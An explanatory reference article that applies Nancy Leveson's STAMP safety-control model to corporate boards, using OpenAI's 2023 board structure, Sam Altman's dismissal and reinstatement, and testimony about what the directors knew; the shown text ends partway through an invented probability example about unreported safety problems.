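# Corporate boards as safety controllers: the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and after

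## What a board needs in order to control safety

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had adopted this structure to keep the pursuit of profit from overriding its mission of safe and widely shared AI. More than nine in ten employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. By 22 November, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Accounts differ on how far safety was the reason for the dismissal; the directors' public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not make the dismissal last a week. The episode raised the question of whether a board can enforce safety constraints, meaning limits that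 a company must not cross, on an AI developer whose executives, staff and investors want to go further or faster.

### Boards, directors and their duties

A board of directors is the small group that holds final authority over a corporation. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, whose pay they also set. They approve decisions too large for managers to make alone, such as the annual budget, a merger or the issue of new shares. They do not run the business from day to day. Most of them have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year, and work from papers that the executives prepare. Committees of a few directors each do much of the detailed work. An audit committee oversees the accounts, a compensation committee deals with executives' pay, and some companies have a committee for risk or safety. A committee can advise the full board, or decide matters itself if the board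 has delegated that power.

In a company, the stockholders elect the directors. Start-up boards usually consist of the founders, representatives of the largest investors and, later, one or two independent directors, who have no job at the company and no tie to its investors, according to a January 2024 article on the OpenAI case by lawyers at the US firm Foley & Lardner. Control then lies roughly with those who have the most money at stake. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and in many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their own successors. They tend to pick people whose background fits the mission, including academics, and people who can bring in donations. Nonprofit directors are freer than company directors because no investor can vote them out, but they also have no bloc of owners who might back them in a fight with management.

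Company and nonprofit directors both owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the body or purpose they serve. In Delaware, where many US start-ups incorporate, this duty has two main parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves reasonably before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own. Foley & Lardner, citing a 1991 decision, notes that Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to the standards they developed for company directors. However, a company's directors ultimately serve the stockholders as a whole, while a charity's directors serve its charitable purpose. Fiduciary duty determines whom directors must serve and how carefully, but it doesn't give them information about the company or influence over its employees.

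### The control loop

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. She introduced her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Older models explain an accident as a chain of failures. In STAMP, an accident happens because neither people nor the design kept the system within its safety constraints, which can occur even when no part breaks. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost on its descent, mistook sensor noise for a landing and shut down the engines too early. Leveson applies the same analysis to organisations, and counts the launch decisions before the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* as failures of control by managers.

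Suppose an operator runs a steel tank in which a chemical reaction gives off gas, and the tank can safely hold a pressure of 10 bar. The safety constraint is that the pressure must stay below 10 bar. The operator is the controller, the person or body that acts on a process to keep it within its limits. A gauge provides feedback, the information about the process that reaches the controller. A vent valve is the actuator, the means of carrying out the operator's decisions, and opening it is a control action. The operator also has a mental picture of the tank, which Leveson calls the process model. In this case, it is that the pressure is 8 bar, is rising by 1 bar a minute, and will fall if the vent is opened. The operator updates the model with each gauge reading, compares it with the constraint, and acts if necessary. The next reading shows the result.

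Delays in such a loop reduce the time left to act. At 8 bar and rising, the operator seems to have two minutes. But if the gauge reading is a minute old, the true pressure is already 9 bar, and if the vent takes thirty seconds to work, the operator has only thirty seconds to decide. Similarly, directors who meet every three months and hear nothing in between may be working from information three months old. Leveson describes the common remedy, which is to delegate control to people closer to the process. For a board, those people are the executives, whose decisions the directors are supposed to check.

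Researchers have begun to apply the approach to AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), loss of control means that a system with controls has come to operate outside its safety constraints. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), researchers analysed a generic AI company that lets AI agents write its code, and took as their concern whether anyone could constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time. The same loop describes the board of such a company:

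| Part of the loop | Pressure vessel | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Operator | Directors; below them, the executives |
| Controlled process | Gas in the tank | Research and the release of models |
| Safety constraint | Pressure stays below 10 bar | For example, no release without a completed safety review |
| Control action | Opening the vent | Orders downward: halt a release, require a test, replace an executive |
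| Actuator | Vent valve | Power over people, money and approvals |
| Feedback | Gauge reading | Reports upward from executives, staff and outside reviewers |
| Process model | The operator's belief about the pressure and its course | The directors' picture of what the models can do and which reviews have taken place |

The table places directors one level above executives because control in an organisation runs in layers. Courts and regulators are above the board, directors give orders to executives, and executives direct the researchers and engineers who train and release the models. An order from the directors therefore reaches a model only through several groups of people, and information about the model usually comes back by the same route.

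### Four conditions for control

Leveson lists four conditions, taken from earlier work on control, that any controller must meet. It must have a goal (the goal condition), be able to affect the process (action), be able to find out what state the process is in (observability), and have a model of the process (model). These conditions are easy to meet when controlling the tank, but each is demanding for a board.

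In Leveson's model, a controller's goal is the set of safety constraints it must enforce. The operator has a single number to work with, but directors have a mission, a budget and a fiduciary duty, and a mission such as "develop AI safely" gives them nothing to check. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, Leveson and John Thomas warn against defining a hazard with the word "unsafe", because the definition is then circular. "No release without a completed safety review" is not circular, since a director can find out whether someone completed the review. It leaves open what counts as an adequate review, and much of the argument is likely to be about that.

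A board's actuators, the means by which it acts on the company, are strong but coarse. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, refuse a budget or withhold an approval, but they cannot retrain a model or rewrite a test. Unless they have secured the right to approve particular releases, they may have few options between questioning the chief executive and replacing them.

Observability limits how well a board can control safety. As Leveson writes, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." One of her examples is a fault that contributed to several major accidents, including Three Mile Island. The control room signal showed only that a valve had received electrical power, but the operators took it as proof that the valve had moved. A board makes the same mistake when it hears that management has ordered a safety review and concludes that the review has happened. People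 can also report false information. Before the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, many workers entered false data in the rig's safety-tracking system, which gave the company a wrong view of safety there. Leveson and Thomas recommend direct links between decision makers and the people who hold safety information, because reports can change as they pass up a chain of command, sometimes deliberately.

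A director may receive every test result for a new AI system and still not know what the results imply, which is why the model condition is separate from the need for information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (2026) cites survey figures for companies in general. Two-thirds of directors say that their boards do not know enough about AI, and only 23 per cent describe themselves as fluent in it. These are self-ratings, mostly from directors of companies that do not build AI, so they are weak evidence about the board of a leading developer, but they do suggest that the pool of suitable directors is small. Leveson's model condition also requires the controller to be able to estimate what a control action will do. For directors about to dismiss a chief executive, the process model has to include how the staff, the investors and the dismissed executive will react.

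### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

A controller can do harm by acting as well as by failing to act. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four cases, and illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

- **The controller does not give a control action that safety requires.** The brakes do not engage on landing. The directors let a release go ahead although nobody has finished the safety review.
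- **The controller gives a control action that causes harm.** The brakes engage during a normal take-off. The directors freeze all releases, and the freeze blocks an update that would have closed a security hole.
- **The control action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The brakes engage too long after touchdown. The directors order a review when customers already have the model, or remove an executive before they have found a successor.
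- **The control action stops too soon or lasts too long.** The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The directors lift a suspension before the engineers have repaired the fault, or keep it in place until staff find ways around it.

Whether a control action is safe depends on the circumstances. A command to brake can be safe on landing but dangerous on take-off. How often a board intervenes therefore doesn't show how well it controls safety, and a dismissal isn't a safety measure merely because the directors meant it as one. An unsafe control action doesn't always cause a loss, since pilots may notice the fault and override the brakes. Leveson and Thomas still count it as unsafe because their method considers the worst case. By the same standard, a board that approves a risky release has exercised poor control even if no harm follows.

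### A fifth condition: the decision must hold

This reference adds a fifth condition that is not part of Leveson's theory. A decision must survive resistance from the people it binds. Unlike gas in a plant, a company's staff can refuse, bargain, appeal to the investors, speak to the press or resign, and they can do these things together.

The fifth condition could count as a strict reading of the action condition, which requires that the controller be able to affect the process. Leveson's classification of accidents already includes the case where someone gives the right order and nobody follows it, and Leveson and Thomas say that a diagram of control "does not assume obedience." The fifth condition deserves a separate place because a board can appear to meet the action condition at first and fail the fifth afterward. It may have full authority to dismiss an executive, use it, see the dismissal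 take effect, and end up reversing the decision a few days later.

The resistance also differs from the disturbances that engineers usually plan for, because the control action itself provokes it. Cold weather affects a tank whether or not the operator touches the valve, but a workforce revolts in response to what the board does, and a more drastic action is likely to provoke a stronger response. If one engineer resigns over a halted release, the directors can replace her. If most of the engineers announce on the same day that they will leave, and a rival has already offered them jobs, the directors must weigh the halt against losing the organisation through which they meant to pursue their goal. The threat can succeed even if nobody resigns. It is weaker when staff have nowhere comparable to go, or when the directors would accept the company's collapse rather than reverse their decision.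 Lawyers at Foley & Lardner conclude that legal control is not the same as actual power.

Resistance can also be gradual. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's argument that unusual governance structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. He calls this shift towards profit "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, and observes that no corporate planner has yet found a watertight defence against it. In his view, directors need a positive reason to pursue the social goal as well as independence from executives and investors. Leveson traces a similar slide at NASA before the *Columbia* accident. Managers were under such pressure to finish the International Space Station on time that they received screen savers counting down the seconds to the deadline. The shuttle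 programme had also relaxed its rule for reviewing hazards, so an anomaly in flight, such as the shedding of foam, no longer triggered a new review. After the accident, NASA moved responsibility for safety standards outside the projects that had to meet them.

In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, an independent technical authority decides which options are acceptably safe, and programme managers may choose only among those. A separate body with equal authority checks compliance. Leveson reports that when she wrote her book, the Navy had lost no submarine that met the programme's requirements. The comparison with OpenAI's board is limited because a naval programme manager cannot take the crew and engineers to a competitor.

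Resistance to a board's decision is sometimes appropriate. Leveson and Thomas point out that pilots sometimes have to disobey air traffic control to save the aircraft, and that a designer may not want every order obeyed. Employees who know the technology better than the directors may be right to oppose a decision based on a faulty process model. A board that could uphold any decision despite resistance would also uphold its mistaken ones, so the fifth condition improves safety only when the other four are already met.

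## The authority OpenAI's board held in 2023

Legally, OpenAI's directors had more power over their company than most boards do. Like the directors of many nonprofits, they answered to no stockholders and chose their own successors. They could also dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason. But none of the published documents that gave them this power contained a rule for stopping a release.

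### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which its founders incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation without stock. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, says its purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which would benefit the public. The charity could not operate for anyone's private gain. If it closed, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to government.

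The board later decided that donations would not pay for the research. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the charity's control, and said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap that each negotiated in advance. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the caps would go to the charity.

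The cap on returns had a safety purpose. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without one, the company might have an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. In 2023, however, the cap can have done little to reduce commercial pressure, because Microsoft was so far below its limit that it still stood to gain from every increase in profit. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, its share of profits was capped at 100 times that sum, or $100 billion. The whole company was worth a reported $80 billion to $90 billion in 2023, according to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024).

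By 2023 the business was a chain of legal entities, which Aprill and colleagues and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) describe in similar terms:

| Entity | Owners | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | None, as it had no stock | Its board of directors |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| Holding company, a limited partnership | The nonprofit, employees and investors | OpenAI GP LLC, as general partner |
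| OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company | The holding company (majority) and Microsoft (minority) | OpenAI GP LLC, as manager |

In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners supply money and have little say. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the nonprofit owned 50 per cent or less of the business. Its directors therefore had authority over the business because the nonprofit was general partner and manager, not because it was the majority owner. Microsoft held 49 per cent of OpenAI Global but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

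Control also helped protect the charity's tax exemption. In a 2003 case about St. David's, a Texas hospital group, a federal appeals court presumed that a charity's partnership with a for-profit company served charitable ends if the charity kept control. OpenAI used this structure until October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

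### Whom the directors had to serve

Investors accepted in writing that the mission came before their returns. OpenAI Global's operating agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and that investors should view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Employees signed similar terms.

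The 2019 rules also limited conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest, so the rule may have become stricter by then.

The directors thus owed their fiduciary duty to the charity and its purposes. The Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, goes further: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Humanity cannot instruct a board or sue it. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner suggest that such strong language may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty. The directors did not have to avoid a decision just because investors would lose money. But a loyal director still had to consider what investors would do, because a decision that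 ruined the company might also destroy the charity's means of pursuing its mission.

No document settled how much profit the directors should give up for safety. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) criticise OpenAI and its rival Anthropic for raising money from investors who want profit, then letting self-appointed people decide how much of it to sacrifice. This is a risk for investors. It also gives the directors freedom to act for safety, but no standard for judging whether they acted when they should have.

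### The votes needed to remove someone

The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016 made OpenAI's directors the corporation's members as well. A nonprofit's members elect its board, so the directors elected and removed one another. A majority could remove a director with or without cause by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice.

The board could remove an officer, such as the chief executive, with or without cause, but only at a meeting or by the written consent of every director. Each director was due at least 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, so a chief executive who sat on the board could expect two days' warning. The majority could avoid giving that warning by first using its power as members to remove him and any allies from the board by written consent. The remaining directors could then dismiss him as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

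These bylaws date from 2016 and allowed at most seven directors. The board had eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended them by then. Later accounts agree on the power of a majority. *Non-profit motives* (The Economist, November 2023) reports that a majority of directors could add or remove board members. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, found that before October 2025 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive.

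At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority was five. Three directors left during the year: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Three of the six who remained were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

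A majority of the six directors was four. If Altman and Brockman both opposed a motion to remove either of them, it needed the votes of all four other directors. The departures had lowered the number of votes required, but any one of those four could block the motion.

The three seats stayed empty partly because nothing forced the directors to fill them. The bylaws set no deadline, and no outside body could appoint anyone. A new director also needed a majority, so the three employees and the three independents could each block the other side's candidates. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, argued that the directors could not agree on replacements because they understood what was at stake. If Altman had removed Toner, he would have had a temporary majority of three to two, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. As an outsider,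 Gwern inferred this from the number of votes and assumed that Sutskever would have sided with Altman. Altman would also have needed a fourth vote to remove Toner.

### The missing rule about releases

OpenAI's founders considered a checkable safety constraint. On 20 November 2015, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk of a plan for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology "that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The Verge describes a trial exhibit containing another early proposal, for a separate "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The bylaws that took effect six weeks after Altman's email include neither arrangement. They cover elections, notice, committees, grants and indemnities, but not releases.

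In the Charter's most specific safety commitment, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI left this promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026.

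To find out whether OpenAI was breaking this promise in November 2023, a director would have had to estimate a rival's chance of building AGI, probably without access to its research, and judge whether the rival shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. Two directors with the same information could have disagreed in good faith. Under the rule in Altman's email, a director could have looked up whether the company had released a technology and whether the minutes recorded the board's consent. She would still have had to judge whether the technology was dangerous enough to need consent, but a rule that covered every major release would have removed most of that difficulty.

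The Charter also warns of a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions, and a director could cite this warning to delay a release. But it commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and an executive could cite that commitment to justify a quick release.

According to *Non-profit motives*, the directors did have authority over one threshold, which was if and when OpenAI had attained AGI. However, neither the mission nor the Charter contained a test for whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. The threshold was also far too high to guide decisions about the models of 2023.

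OpenAI published its first written framework of risk thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, a month after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* reports that the board would receive monthly documentation from the company's Preparedness team. Before the framework, OpenAI had a few formal safety processes, but it had published nothing that linked a level of risk to a decision to hold back a model.

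A broad mission covers hazards that nobody foresaw in 2015, and executives cannot satisfy it by meeting the letter of a rule. The directors also did not need to prove a breach, since they could dismiss an officer without cause. But a broad mission makes decisions harder to defend to the people who have to accept them. Directors who halt a release because the company skipped a required review can point to the rule and the missing document, whereas directors who act because they believe the mission is at risk are asking staff and investors to trust their judgement. OpenAI's board met the goal condition only in this weaker sense, because its goal was a broad mission.

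### Giving an order and having it carried out

The board had the legal authority to order a halt to a release, even though no document mentioned releases. Under the bylaws, the directors exercised all the corporation's powers or delegated them, and the president ran the business subject to the board's control. This authority extended through OpenAI GP LLC to the entities below it.

The board could order a halt to a release, but it needed the cooperation of engineers at the capped-profit company to carry out the order. The engineers had agreed that the Charter came before their financial stake, which limited their claims to money but did not oblige them to stay in their jobs. The company also depended on Microsoft for capital and computing power.

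In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) pairs this with a later remark by the philosopher Toby Ord: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Altman was right that the board had the formal authority to fire him, but the directors could not make people work under his successors, so they failed the fifth condition.

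### Who could challenge the board in court

State attorneys general had the clearest right to act. Aprill and colleagues write that Delaware's attorney general can enforce the directors' duties and protect a charity's assets. California's may have had similar authority over assets there, but only Delaware can decide questions about who sits on the board. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, says attorneys general could also enforce the duty to put the charitable purpose first. The consumer group Public Citizen noted that California's attorney general can seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. But Aprill and colleagues describe Delaware as remarkably hands-off in regulating nonprofits, and doubt that regulators with depleted budgets could intervene effectively.

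A director might also have sued the others on the charity's behalf. In Delaware, only a nonprofit's members can bring such a claim, and under OpenAI's bylaws the directors were the members. A director who left the board immediately stopped being a member, so a majority that removed a colleague might also have ended her right to sue. The certificate of incorporation, however, provides that the corporation has no members. Aprill and colleagues thought that ousted directors might still be able to sue but were unlikely to want to.

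Anyone else's right to sue was doubtful. Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, later sued. According to a filing by OpenAI (2026), the court dismissed the three claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them. Four claims he brought on his own behalf, including breach of charitable trust, remained for trial.

Investors and employees also could not easily argue that the directors had neglected their financial interests, because they had signed agreements that put the mission first. Nor could they replace the board. Fortune (2023) noted that investors had no say in OpenAI's governance. They could still sue if the company broke a term of their contracts, but the terms OpenAI has published promise them neither a profit nor a say in who ran the company.

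## What the directors knew, and how they learned it

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive or order a halt to a release, but they depended largely on the chief executive for the information they needed to decide whether to do either. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in May 2026 that she had at first been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investor pressure. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

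Most of the evidence comes from people who removed Altman or helped remove him. Helen Toner gave an interview in May 2024, Ilya Sutskever answered lawyers' questions under oath in October 2025, and several witnesses testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on confidential memos and more than 100 interviews, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. In court, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When the lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so.

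### ChatGPT and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in her interview on *The TED AI Show* that nobody had told the board in advance: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath for the trial, adding that she was "used to" the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

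It is less clear that Altman had to tell the directors about the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI presented it as a free research preview, built on a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series, and its executives may not have seen the launch as a matter for the board. OpenAI's published rules did not require it to tell the directors about a release. But model releases are what a safety-minded board most needs to watch, and the directors learned of this one when the public did, too late to order a delay.

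Toner's next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. In the interview, transcribed on a podcast site as *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, she said Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, although he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. If Altman owned the fund in name only, with no share of its profits, he could have had no financial interest and still have left out something the directors needed to know. The board could not apply its conflict-of-interest rule to holdings it did not know about. McCauley testified that she had tried to introduce a stricter policy on such conflicts that would cover the effect of Altman's investments on his leadership, according to EFE's *Exmiembro de junta de OpenAI acusa a Sam Altman*.

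### The safety reviews of GPT-4

Toner's most serious claim, for a board meant to enforce safety constraints, is that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". She said this made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes worked. False reassurance is worse than no information, because missing information at least alerts directors to a problem.

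One of these processes was an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Lawyers and witnesses call it the DSB, for Deployment Safety Board. Two episodes involving it have come out:

- **GPT-4 in India.** The model went into use there before a safety review, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which counts the episode among the red flags that preceded Altman's dismissal.
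- **GPT-4 Turbo.** Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, recounts. The model was evidently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, because Sutskever described the same dispute in a memo to the directors.

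Murati's testimony is direct evidence that Altman gave her a false account, but it does not establish whether OpenAI skipped the review. Sutskever said in 2025 that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Musk's lawyer contended at trial that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The lawyer asked Musk's expert witness, David Schizer, to assume those facts, and Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

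Altman made the disputed statement to Murati, and the directors heard of it through Sutskever. If the safety board had routinely sent the directors a dated record of each approval, they could have checked whether it had approved GPT-4 Turbo. Without such a record, they had to choose between Altman's word and Sutskever's account of what Murati had told him.

### What Altman told directors about one another

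In October 2023, Toner published a paper that Altman saw as criticism of OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it mainly for praising Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He thought it was a strange thing for an OpenAI director to write, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea.

Toner says Altman tried to push her out by "lying to other board members". Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had earlier reported the same. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

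McCauley's supposed view mattered because she could have cast the fourth vote Altman needed to remove Toner. A director who believed she had already agreed might have treated the matter as settled.

This was also the easiest of Altman's alleged false statements to check, since the directors only had to ask one another. But Sutskever said he had "not too frequently" interacted with Toner in 2023, or with McCauley. People who rarely speak outside meetings can go for weeks with a wrong idea of what their colleagues think.

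### The Sutskever memos

According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns. Sutskever described what followed in a deposition on 1 October 2025, which a reader posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He talked to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo. It began by claiming that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

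Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He left Altman out because he believed that Altman "would just find a way" to make the discussions go away. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

Sutskever testified to a 52-page memo on Altman. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* says that the New Yorker counted roughly 70 pages, but that count also includes material on Brockman. If the counts are otherwise alike, the Brockman memo was about 18 pages long.

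Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's trial testimony that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, however, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but that "planning" was the wrong word, because it had not been feasible. He had been waiting for a majority of the board to be "not obviously friendly with Sam". The memo came later, after the independent directors asked for it.

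A director with serious doubts about the chief executive's honesty waited most of a year or longer because he expected the other directors to side with Altman. Monthly meetings would not have shortened that delay. The independent directors heard from him, the board member who knew most about the company's research, only after the departures of 2023.

### What came from Murati, and what Sutskever checked

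Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman, and a review of Altman that she had written. One section of the memo alleged "subtle retaliation" after she gave Altman feedback. Other sections described quarrels among executives, some of which were years old. In one quarrel, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms.

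Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had checked very little of this material:

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about a colleague's legal opinion on the safety board | Murati | Did not speak to the colleague, Jason Kwon |
| The start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was relaying a conversation with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | Did not speak to Lightcap |
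| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman retaliated against Murati | Murati | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |

When asked why he had not gone to the people named, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati. The memo listed several people for the directors to interview. He did not know whether anyone had interviewed them, and could not recall discussing it with the other directors. He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

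This does not make the memo false. A screenshot of a text message is first-hand evidence of what the sender wrote, though not that the sender was right. Murati has also confirmed part of the memo under oath. She testified that she was concerned about Altman saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had sown distrust among the executives and at times deceived her.

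But Murati, the memo's main source, did not share its conclusion. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time". Both accounts can be true, since an executive may complain about her boss for months without wanting him gone.

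The New Yorker found a second set of notes, by Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article as saying that these and Sutskever's notes amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's notes are useful because they don't depend on Murati, but he had left OpenAI years before the dismissal and now runs one of its main competitors.

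### A board that saw through one window

Observability was the weakest of the four basic conditions for this board. The board's regular information came from Altman. The other two directors with inside knowledge, Brockman and Sutskever, worked under him. The independent directors had no staff of their own, and no outside assessor reported to them.

Toner and McCauley also spent limited time at the company. Sutskever saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Neither she nor Toner attended every meeting in person, and he believed Toner lived in Washington for at least part of the period. He said they seemed to have "some familiarity" with the company's operations, but he found this hard to judge. He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, and OpenAI had an interest in portraying the directors as remote. Still, occasional attendance is normal for outside directors,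 who can make up for it only if someone reliable tells them what happens between meetings.

Information reached the directors by other routes. They found out about ChatGPT from social media, and about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo from Sutskever. But these routes depended on chance or someone's courage, and the information usually arrived after the event. Executives who wanted to report a problem had to go around the person who decided their pay and duties. Leveson and Thomas's advice to link decision makers directly with the people who hold safety information addresses this weakness. Courts have a related expectation that company boards will have a system for reporting serious risks.

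### An invented example: the silent quarter

A simple calculation can show how much a board should conclude from hearing nothing. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a serious safety problem arises at a company in 10 per cent of quarters, and that when one does, the chief executive reports it to the board with probability *r*. A quarter is silent if the board hears of no problem, either because there was none or because the executive kept quiet. The chance that a silent quarter hides a problem is the share of quarters with an unreported problem divided by the share of all silent quarters:

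0.1 × (1 − *r*) ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *r*)]

In 1,000 quarters, 900 have no problem and 100 have one. The results for three kinds of executive, and for one of them with an independent channel added, are as follows:

| Reporting | Problems the board hears of | Hidden problems | Silent quarters | Chance that a silent quarter hides a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 910 | 10 ÷ 910, about 1% |
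| *r* = 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 970 | 70 ÷ 970, about 7% |
| *r* = 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10% |
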